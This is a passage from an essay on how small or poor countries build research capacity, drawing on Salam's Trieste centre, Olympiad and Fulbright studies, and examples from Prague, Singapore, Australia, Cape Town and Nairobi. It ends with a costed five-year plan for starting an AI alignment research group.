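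The right to return is the clever part of this design. A physicist who visits once can learn a method and meet some people, but will probably get stuck on something a year later. An associate could bring the problem back to Trieste. Associates also didn't have to resign from their universities at home, compete for jobs abroad or apply for a new grant before each trip. Mohamed Hassan ran an academy of scientists from developing countries that Salam founded. An introduction to one of his articles describes the scheme as a way for scientists from developing countries to continue their careers without leaving their countries.

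There is little evidence about whether it worked. The IAEA has reported that the centre hosts about 6,000 scientists a year, but that figure includes many people who aren't associates, and a week's visit may change nothing. There seems to be no published study comparing associates with similar physicists who applied and didn't get a place. Visitors' accounts are mostly warm, but guests of the centre would be expected to speak well of it.

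A former student on the centre's diploma course gives one of the more critical accounts. In ICTP's *New Course of Action*, the student praises the centre's work over nearly 40 years but observes that in some developing countries neither scientists' working conditions nor their career prospects had improved greatly. The student doesn't blame the centre, and it would be unfair to, because a centre in Italy can't raise salaries in Lahore or reduce the hours a university expects its staff to teach. It did try to help with what people lacked at home, for example by sending them old runs of journals donated by individuals.

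Salam also had reasons other than isolation to emigrate. *Abdus Salam*, a historical study of his emigration, points out that Imperial College London was expanding quickly in the mid-1950s and wanted to strengthen its basic sciences. Salam became a professor there in 1957. He also belonged to the Ahmadi community, which was the target of violent riots in Lahore in 1953. Regular visits to Europe would have kept him in touch with other physicists, but they wouldn't have made Lahore safer or stopped Imperial from offering him a better job.

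### Denmark and Israel

Pakistan was both poor and far from the main research centres, so we can't tell from Salam's case how much each mattered. Countries that share only some of these conditions are more informative. The sociologist Thomas Schott compared mathematics in Denmark and Israel in a project from 1979 to 1986, according to his University of Southern Denmark staff page (*Personlig profil*). He was interested in how a small country's research depends on its ties with scientists abroad.

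Denmark and Israel make a good comparison. Each has only a few million people, good universities and enough money to send mathematicians to conferences. But Danes can reach German universities by train, while Israelis have to fly for several hours to reach any of the large centres in Europe and much longer to reach America.

A Times Higher Education ranking of countries by citations per paper in mathematics suggests that neither small size nor distance prevents good work. Denmark came first with 4.49, ahead of the United States with 4.36. Israel, which is more distant than Denmark, came 14th with 3.69, just above Germany and France. But Israel published 5,214 papers, more than three times Denmark's 1,477, with a population only moderately larger, so the figures don't show that distance put it at a disadvantage.

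Comparisons of citations per paper are hard to interpret because citations depend on which topics a country's mathematicians choose and how often they write with well-known foreigners. Israel also gained much of its mathematical strength through immigration. Abraham Fraenkel, for example, was already a leading set theorist when he moved from Germany to Jerusalem in 1929, and many Soviet mathematicians arrived in the 1990s. A country that receives experienced researchers doesn't have to wait for its first students to become supervisors.

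*International Contact and Research Performance*, a study of researchers in small countries, found a fairly strong correlation between how often they had contact with foreign colleagues and how much they published internationally. This held in every field, from medicine to the humanities. Researchers whom conference organisers had invited to speak were considerably more productive than those who had offered a paper themselves. But organisers invite people because they have already done good work, so part of the correlation must exist because good research leads to contact.

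In Schott's later surveys of scientists in five countries, including Denmark and Mexico, respondents looked to the leading countries for influence and recognition even more than those countries' share of research would explain. This suggests why contact can be so one-sided. A Danish mathematician may know exactly what people at Princeton are working on, while people at Princeton know nothing about the work being done in Denmark. *Fundamenta Mathematicae* partly solved this problem for Warsaw, since foreign set theorists had to read it to keep up with their field.

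### Equal scores, unequal careers

Low income is easier to study because researchers can compare many countries at once. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) follows all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends up to six school students to this contest, and everyone attempts the same six problems for a maximum of 42 points, so the scores give a common measure of teenagers' ability to solve mathematical problems. Agarwal and Gaule looked up who had taken a doctorate in mathematics and counted each person's papers and citations up to 2015.

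The scores predicted later research quite well. Each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate and with 2.6% more publications. But among contestants with the same score from the same year, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than those from high-income countries. That is a large gap, since only 22% of all contestants earned one. They were also about half as likely to earn one at a top-ten university.

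Agarwal and Gaule report that contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. These percentages are approximate because they come from a logarithmic scale, on which a difference of 0.34 means about 29% fewer publications, and because the method adds one to every contestant's count, as so many never published in mathematics. The pattern is more certain than the exact numbers because the gap shrinks steadily as national income rises. On the same scale, the difference in publications was 0.19 for lower-middle-income countries and 0.08 for upper-middle-income ones.

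One possible reason is that teenagers in poor countries train harder for the contest because a medal can win them a university place, so the same score might reflect more preparation and less interest in research. Their universities may also be worse, or they may need to earn money sooner. Medallists from poorer countries were no more likely than others to turn up in other academic subjects or in visible industry jobs, so there is little sign that they were doing research elsewhere. Agarwal and Gaule can't say which explanation is right.

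The study also leaves out people who never reached the contest, such as a gifted child in a village without a good mathematics teacher. High-income countries had about 15% of the world's population but sent 48% of the contestants and won 64% of the gold medals. The full loss is therefore probably larger than the gap among contestants.

Studying abroad is one way to close the gap. In a follow-up study, *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues report that 66% of contestants from developing countries want to study in the United States but only 25% manage it. They estimate that paying for such students could raise the scientific output of future contestants by 42%. This would be very good for mathematics, but the students' home countries might gain little if most of them stayed in America.

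### Scientists whose visas made them leave

Some governments respond by requiring students to come home. The American government's Fulbright programme also requires this of the foreign students it supports, whose visas oblige them to spend two years in their own country before they can return to work in the United States. *The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation in Science* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2012) uses this rule to study how leaving the United States affects a scientist's research.

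One study matched 244 Fulbright students who earned American doctorates in science or engineering, mostly in the 1990s, with foreign students who were free to stay in the United States. Each pair came from the same department and, where possible, had the same supervisor. The Fulbright students spent 76% of the following years outside the United States, compared with 35% for the others. On average, the Fulbright students published somewhat less, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

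The average combines very different results for rich and poor countries. The table compares Fulbright students with students who were free to stay, by the average income of their home country. A country at the 25th percentile is richer than a quarter of all countries. In most sciences, the first author has done most of the work and the last author runs the laboratory.

| Income of home country | All papers | Papers as first author | Papers as last author |
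|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 50% fewer | 50% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 50th percentile | 34% fewer | 28% fewer | 59% fewer |
| 75th percentile | 17% fewer | 2% fewer | 18% fewer |
| 90th percentile | 5% fewer | 17% more | 21% more |

Chance could easily explain all the differences in the bottom two rows, but not those in the top two. Citations followed the same pattern. Kahn and MacGarvie report an 86% loss in total citations at the 25th percentile, although their regression coefficients imply about 69%.

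The figures for the poorest countries are based on few people. Only 16 of the 244 Fulbright students came from sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa, while 93 came from Mexico. The estimate at the 25th percentile therefore relies heavily on the assumption that a trend across richer countries also holds in poorer ones.

A more basic objection is that the two groups may have differed from the start. *Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation*, a comment published with the study, argues that Fulbright students don't appear to be a random selection. A very promising student who wants to stay in America has good reason to refuse a scholarship that requires them to return home. When Kahn and MacGarvie controlled for what students had published by graduation, the average difference in later papers fell from 22% to 6%, but the contrast between rich and poor countries remained.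 If Fulbright students were just weaker, those from rich countries should have fallen behind too, unless the best students avoided the scholarship mainly in poor countries.

Comparing students by whether the return rule applied to them also understates the effect of location, because some Fulbright students managed to stay and a third of the others left anyway. Kahn and MacGarvie (2008) adjusted for this in *How Important is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, an early draft of a related article. They estimated that scientists living in a country of median income published 57% fewer papers than they would have in the United States. For a country at the 90th percentile of income, the reduction was 8%, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The final article, published under the same title (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016), keeps the main conclusion that scientists in the richest countries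 can expect to be as productive as in the United States.

Even scientists in rich countries lost some contact with researchers in America. In the 2008 draft, living abroad cut the share of papers with an American co-author from another institution by about 26 percentage points, when the average share was 49%. The loss was similar at every level of national income. Scientists in rich countries evidently found other collaborators, much as political scientists did when a hurricane cancelled their conference.

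Home countries gained from the rule, although science as a whole probably lost. Fulbright students produced about 76% more papers with an author in their home country than the comparison group did, and about 48% fewer with an author in the United States. A government that pays for doctorates abroad may reasonably consider this worthwhile, but scientists who return to a poor country can end up publishing half as many papers as they otherwise would.

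### Few people, long distances and low incomes

People often call a country "small" when they mean remote or poor. Pakistan had more than 70 million inhabitants when Salam felt alone in Lahore, and Poland had about 27 million in 1921. But both had few researchers in any one branch of their science, which is what matters to someone looking for a colleague. Five mathematicians in five different branches can't check one another's proofs, whereas five in the same branch form ten possible pairs who can. Janiszewski's plan addressed this problem, and a country of five million people could use it too. But the evidence for it comes mostly from a few famous cases, and there are no matched comparisons like those available for income.

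Distance seems to matter mainly because it reduces contact, and money can make up for much of that. New Zealand is about as far from Europe as a country can be, yet it had 3.51 citations per paper in the Times Higher Education ranking, almost the same as France. Politics can isolate scientists as much as distance can. The Soviet Union had a large and excellent physics community, but it was slow to take up Feynman diagrams until its physicists could meet Americans again.

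The Mexican students in the Fulbright study allow a small test of whether distance from the United States holds scientists back. Mexico borders the United States, so if distance were the main obstacle, Mexicans who went home should have done better than people who returned to distant countries of similar income. Kahn and MacGarvie found no significant difference on seven of eight measures of papers and citations. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect of distance, but low national income looks like the more serious obstacle.

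Income is also the condition with the best evidence, although it is a proxy for several others. A poor country is likely to have worse laboratories, heavier teaching loads, lower salaries and fewer local colleagues. Laboratories can't be the whole explanation, because the Olympiad study found a large gap in mathematics, which needs hardly any equipment. Salaries and posts probably matter a lot, as they did for Tarski in Warsaw.

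These conditions call for different kinds of help. Denmark can afford to fly its mathematicians anywhere, so it would gain little from a scheme like Salam's, but it may still have too few people to cover every branch of mathematics. India has many mathematicians, but working on a shared topic wouldn't pay for their posts. Under Salam's scheme, an associate from a poor university had good colleagues in Trieste for up to three months at a time, then went home to the same salary and teaching hours.

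## Ways for a small country to contribute to alignment research

If the roughly 600 technical researchers in Stephen McAleese's estimate were spread across the rich countries in proportion to population, a country of five million would have about 2.3 of them (600 × 5/1,300, since the rich countries have about 1.3 billion people). This is only illustrative, because the count is rough and most alignment researchers live near a few cities such as Berkeley and London. But two or three people are too few for a working group, especially if one studies interpretability and another studies agent foundations. Six people on one topic would be more than twice the country's proportional share of researchers on all topics.

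### Four responses

A small country can send people abroad and pay for their return, persuade its researchers to concentrate on one topic, build a group around an experienced researcher, or enrol people in programmes taught remotely. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how long fellowships and doctorates last.

| Response | Cost | Time to a first productive researcher | Main risk |
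|---|---|---|---|
| Send people abroad and fund their return | Little for a fellowship if the host pays, then perhaps $230,000 a year for a small group at home | 2–4 years after a fellowship, 6–8 years with a doctorate | They don't come back |
| Concentrate on one topic | Little beyond existing salaries | 1–3 years, if good researchers in related subjects will switch | The topic goes out of date |
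| Build a local group | $400,000–700,000 a year | None for the leader, 3–4 years for the first trainee | The leader leaves |
| Join remote programmes | From about $600 a person, if the organisers work unpaid | 3–5 years | Graduates have nobody to work with |

The $230,000 comes from a Czech grant for scientists in any subject. The Czech Science Foundation offers up to 25 million crowns (a little over $1.1 million) over five years to researchers who have significant experience abroad and finished their doctorates within the past eight years, and they can use it to start their own research group. Scientists abroad don't have to return home, but those who do get a job and money to hire colleagues.

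A country can combine these responses. The best person to lead a local group may be someone who has returned from abroad, and their research topic can become the national speciality.

### Prague and Singapore

Alignment research in Prague developed roughly this way. According to MATS's short profile *Jan Kulveit*, he took a doctorate in physics at Charles University and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before co-founding the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS). The group, based at his old university, helped develop the idea of "gradual disempowerment", the worry that people could lose influence bit by bit as society relies on AI for more of its work, even if no AI system ever seizes power.

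ACS is still a small team. It has advertised one- or two-year contracts at $80,000 to $300,000, with a choice of working in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Although it is firmly based in Prague, it evidently expects some of the people it wants to live elsewhere. It trains newcomers mainly by employing them, and there seems to be no published record of where they went next.

Singapore, with about six million people, is closer in size to the imagined country, but its government has much more money to spend. The Singapore AI Safety Institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre received S$50 million for five years from October 2022. That money also pays for other work, such as secure data sharing, so the total greatly overstates what Singapore spends on AI safety. The centre aims to train 100 researchers and engineers in digital trust,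 but neither its description of its work nor the institute's includes a staff count or information on where trainees have gone.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute has concentrated on testing AI agents and testing models in many languages. With its Korean counterpart, it checked whether agents could complete routine office tasks without leaking private data. It has also run joint tests with Japan and Canada. In 2026 it brought together participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to look for data leaks in English and regional languages, and found that many applications protected users poorly in languages other than English.

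This is a sensible speciality for a country with four official languages, since an American laboratory has less reason to check how its model behaves in Malay. But much of this work concerns security and reliability, and only some of it tests whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended. A model that leaks a customer's address, for example, may be unreliable without pursuing the wrong goals.

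Alignment researchers in Singapore can also work outside government. Members of the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a shared office, have worked there for foreign groups such as Truthful AI and Apart Research. In July 2026 the American nonprofit FAR.AI announced its first office abroad, in Singapore (*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*). FutureCIO (2026) reports that FAR.AI already worked with the country's cybersecurity agency and had research ties with the National University of Singapore. A local graduate can therefore hope to join an established team without emigrating, which is rare in a country this small.

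The hub's first residential fellowship finished on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to know what its fellows will do. The fellowship offered S$5,000 a month, housing and weekly advice from mentors at institutions including Oxford, Tsinghua and Fudan, according to *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship Applications Open*. Singapore is one of the few places where a newcomer could expect to meet both Western and Chinese safety researchers.

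### A local class with a remote teacher

In early 2025, AI Safety Australia and New Zealand had one paid employee, its director Yanni Kyriacos, and a dozen volunteers. His *Year 2 Funding Proposal* reports meetups in six cities with more than 350 participants, a careers conference and a new shared office in Sydney. These activities mostly help people meet and find opportunities. The group's main contribution to research training was helping to launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), which teaches ARENA's programming curriculum part-time.

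*Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* (Gardner-Challis and Castaing) describes the first course, which ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met every Saturday for 14 weeks and programmed in pairs, with a different partner each week. The teacher helped them online. Each participant paid a deposit of A$150 and got A$165 back for finishing. Of the 21 who started, 19 finished. On average, they estimated that they'd have had a 42% chance of completing the curriculum alone.

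The course cost A$899 per participant, or about US$575. It had free rooms, and its organisers were either volunteers or paid from other grants, so a country that copied it should expect to pay more. A teacher hired at the rate TARA advertised in 2026 (A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week) would alone cost around A$14,600, compared with A$18,880 for the whole first course. The course would still be cheap compared with flying 20 people to London for five weeks.

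*Zac Broeren's Quick takes* (2026) reports that nine of the 15 graduates TARA traced had obtained a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. If none of the four graduates it couldn't trace did, the share falls from 60% to 47%. Either figure is encouraging, and selection probably explains less of TARA's result than of MATS's, since TARA accepted almost half of its applicants (21 of 46). But a fellowship is further training, and some of the roles may not involve research. TARA also doesn't report how many of the nine still live in Australia.

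Australia has some employers for these graduates. Lyptus Research, a nonprofit, gave an AI agent a budget to create a successor with "improved character", then gave each successor the same task. *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum* reports that traits such as warmth and assertiveness settled at fairly sensible levels after several rounds. The Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025* lists three joint tests with government safety institutes and a report on the risks of systems with several AI agents.

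The Australian government has also set up a safety institute with A$29.9 million over four years, but only A$3.5 million of that was for its first financial year, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. The institute was still recruiting in early 2026. New Zealand, which has about five million people, depends more heavily on ties with Australia, and TARA listed Auckland as a possible city for its second round of 2026.

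### Fellows in Cape Town and Nairobi

AI Safety South Africa found a different way to manage without many senior researchers. From January to April 2026, it ran a fellowship in Cape Town on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together instead of harming one another. The ten fellows lived in the city, but their mentors worked at places such as Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. Local research managers helped the fellows with their projects and careers.

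*Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a crowdfunding appeal on Manifund, put the cost at about $20,500 per fellow, of which stipends took 46% and computing 2%. The appeal listed three operations staff. The organisation running the fellowship had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute for research on evaluations, so it did some research as well as training.

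The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that about one applicant in 100 got a place. Omer Abead designed a way to test whether agents can identify when it is appropriate to share private information. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built a tool for studying whether agents can represent people's views faithfully in a debate. These are reasonable results for three months, though choosing so few of the applicants must explain some of them. The fellows came from South Africa, Sudan and six countries outside Africa, so the fellowship wasn't mainly a way of training South Africans.

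Nairobi's ILINA Program recruits Africans, mostly for work on law and policy. Its junior fellowship consists of a seminar followed by a mentored project, with a stipend of $12,000, according to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*. The program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* includes African AI policy, legal protection for whistleblowers, liability for harm, and designing and running tests of misuse, such as whether a model can manipulate people. ILINA says that its alumni have joined leading fellowships and governance organisations, but gives no numbers. One of its scholars, Gathoni Ireri, also works for the University of Cape Town, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*.

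ILINA may be useful to Kenya even if it produces few alignment researchers, since a government needs people who can write AI law. But a country that wants technical research shouldn't expect a policy fellowship to produce it.

A volunteer group nearby had trouble going beyond introductory teaching. Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* describes a course with 40 learners from six countries, 22 of whom finished it. Several had promising projects, but the organisers had neither the staff nor the money to help them continue.

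### When trained people leave

When a researcher moves to London, the country that paid for their training loses them, but the field may still benefit because London has more supervisors and more colleagues who can spot a bad idea. How much it benefits probably depends on the researcher's home country. Going home reduced the output of Fulbright scientists from poor countries far more than it did for those from rich countries, so emigration from Kenya should help the field more than emigration from Denmark.

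But emigration can also hurt the field. A researcher who supervises two trainees a year would be one of many supervisors in Berkeley but might be the only one in Auckland, and could train people there who can't leave because of family or work. If those people are as able as the applicants Berkeley turns away, the researcher would do as much for the field in Auckland as in Berkeley, and far more for New Zealand.

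The organisations' records suggest that many people leave, though nobody has published a count by country. Leo Hyams, who runs AI Safety South Africa, claims to have helped at least ten people move into AI safety, including a MATS fellow and an engineer at BlueDot. PIBBSS, which trains researchers from other disciplines, began a fellowship in Cape Town in November 2026. *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* advertises it partly by citing past PIBBSS fellows at Anthropic, Google and Oxford.

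People who leave can still help at home. Cecil Abungu, for example, coordinates ILINA while he is a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. Emigrants can also mentor remotely or recommend people for jobs abroad. However, a programme run from another continent needs someone at home to deal with daily problems, as the research managers did in Cape Town.

Funders also differ in how much they care where graduates live. A finance ministry has more reason to care than a foreign philanthropist who wants more alignment research, and it may be tempted to make graduates sign an agreement to return. Offering them a job at home is better, because someone who has to return to a city with no alignment group may take ordinary software work there, and then neither the country nor the field gets a researcher.

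### Visas, computing power and time zones

Sending people abroad works only if they can enter the country. MATS runs mainly in Berkeley and London, and a good applicant may be unable to get a visa for either. The organisers of the first Cape Town fellowship gave this as one reason for choosing the city. PIBBSS's fellows in Cape Town receive $3,000 a month, accommodation and letters to support a short-term visa, according to Opportunity Desk (2026). But when the fellowship ends, a fellow who gets a job in London needs another visa, and one who wants to stay in Cape Town may need one too.

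Money can solve much of the shortage of computing power. The Cape Town budget allots 2% to computing, or about $410 per fellow. If a powerful processor rents for $3 an hour, this pays for less than six days on one processor. A student can examine a small open model with that much computing but would have trouble training one. The Cape Town fellows probably had more than $410 worth, because the computing company Lambda donated processor time. The Singapore fellowship allows up to $30,000 per project, enough to run eight such processors for about seven weeks.

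Full access to the strongest models is hard to buy. Anyone can pay to query a commercial model, but its makers don't let customers inspect its internal workings or training data. Governments can ask for more access than a private group would get. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science* mentions agreements with leading AI companies and joint tests with other countries, but neither guarantees that a small group can see inside a model. A small country would therefore do well to choose research that needs only open models, such as interpretability or tests with planted faults.

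How easily a newcomer can speak to a mentor depends more on shared working hours than on distance. At 9 a.m. on a winter morning in Berkeley, it is 6 p.m. in Prague and 1 a.m. in Singapore. Auckland is farther from Berkeley than Prague is, but 9 a.m. in Auckland is noon or early afternoon the day before in Berkeley, so the two cities share several working hours. Auckland and London share none. A New Zealander should therefore look for a mentor in California, and a South African for one in Europe, where the time differs from Cape Town's by at most two hours.

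A student whose mentor is asleep may spend a day on a mistake that the mentor could have caught in a five-minute conversation. TARA deals with this by hiring teachers in Australian, New Zealand or Indian time zones.

### The same funder in three countries

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, pays for a surprising share of this work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $706,000 from him for ACS, $369,000 for ILINA and $336,000 for the Singapore hub. These grants total $1.4 million, only about 4% of what the fund recommended that year, but if Tallinn lost interest, groups in three countries could be in trouble at once.

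ACS would receive $306,000 of its award only if it raised matching donations from others. The fund hopes that such pledges will bring in new donors and make the groups less dependent on it. This is a good incentive if other donors exist, but a group in a country with no tradition of funding AI safety might find none and lose the money.

A single grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid the only full-time salary at Kyriacos's organisation until May 2025. In March 2025, Kyriacos needed $121,070 to keep the organisation running for another 12 months, and without new money within two months, volunteers would have had to take over. FAR.AI, by comparison, received commitments of over $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*).

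Small groups can apply to the Alignment Project, a global fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. The fund has £27 million for alignment research and has announced its first 60 grants. A group's own government may be a more dependable second funder, since it has a reason to keep the group in the country.

### Five years and $3 million

Suppose a country of five million sets aside $3 million for alignment research over five years. It hires one experienced researcher, who spends the first year setting up the group and then takes on two apprentices each year. A part-time local course, like TARA, helps find them. The prices below are guesses, but in line with those of the programmes above.

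| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Leader, at $200,000 a year | $1,000,000 |
| Course for 15 people a year, at $3,000 each | $225,000 |
| Eight one-year apprenticeships, at $50,000 each | $400,000 |
| Jobs for successful apprentices, at $90,000 a year | $540,000 |
| Computing, travel and visitors | $500,000 |
| Reserve | $335,000 |

If half of the eight apprentices succeed, the plan trains four researchers. If three-quarters of those stay, the country gains four researchers, the three who stay and the leader. The field also gains four, but these are the four trainees, including the one who works abroad, because the leader was already a researcher.

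The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its fractions are averages over many such countries.

| Change | Researchers trained | Researchers in the country after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| The leader arrives two years late | 2 | 2.5 |
| 23% of apprentices succeed, as on the early phage courses | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| A quarter of successful apprentices stay | 4 | 2 |
| The leader leaves after three years | 2 | 1.5 |
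| The course takes 30 people a year | 4 | 4 |

As in the growth model, a bigger course adds no researchers as long as the leader can take only two apprentices a year, and doubling the course would use up two-thirds of the reserve. Losing the leader does the most damage. A country should therefore find its leader before it advertises a course, and spend some of the reserve on keeping that person.

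How much the field gains depends on whether the leader was already supervising apprentices. If the leader supervised two a year in London, moving to a smaller country adds no training places, and the field gains only if the new apprentices are better than those London would have had. If the leader had no time or permission to supervise before, all eight apprenticeships are new. Sending people to fellowships abroad also adds no training places, because each place one country's applicant wins is one that somebody else doesn't get.

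Five years is also too short to judge the plan properly. By then, the first apprentices would have had only three years of independent research, and the last would have just finished training. With four people and the same computing budget, the group would cost $570,000 a year, so the reserve would last about seven months. A government that expects to stop paying after year five should promise fewer jobs from the start, or it will have to let go of people it has trained.

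If no suitable leader will come, the $1 million for the leader's salary would pay for about 48 fellowships at Cape Town's cost per fellow, provided foreign mentors volunteered their time. If one fellow in ten became a productive researcher, this would produce about five, roughly as many as the original plan. But a country of five million would struggle to find ten strong candidates of its own every year, so many fellows would be foreigners on short visas. The field might benefit just as much, but the country could end up with hardly any researchers.
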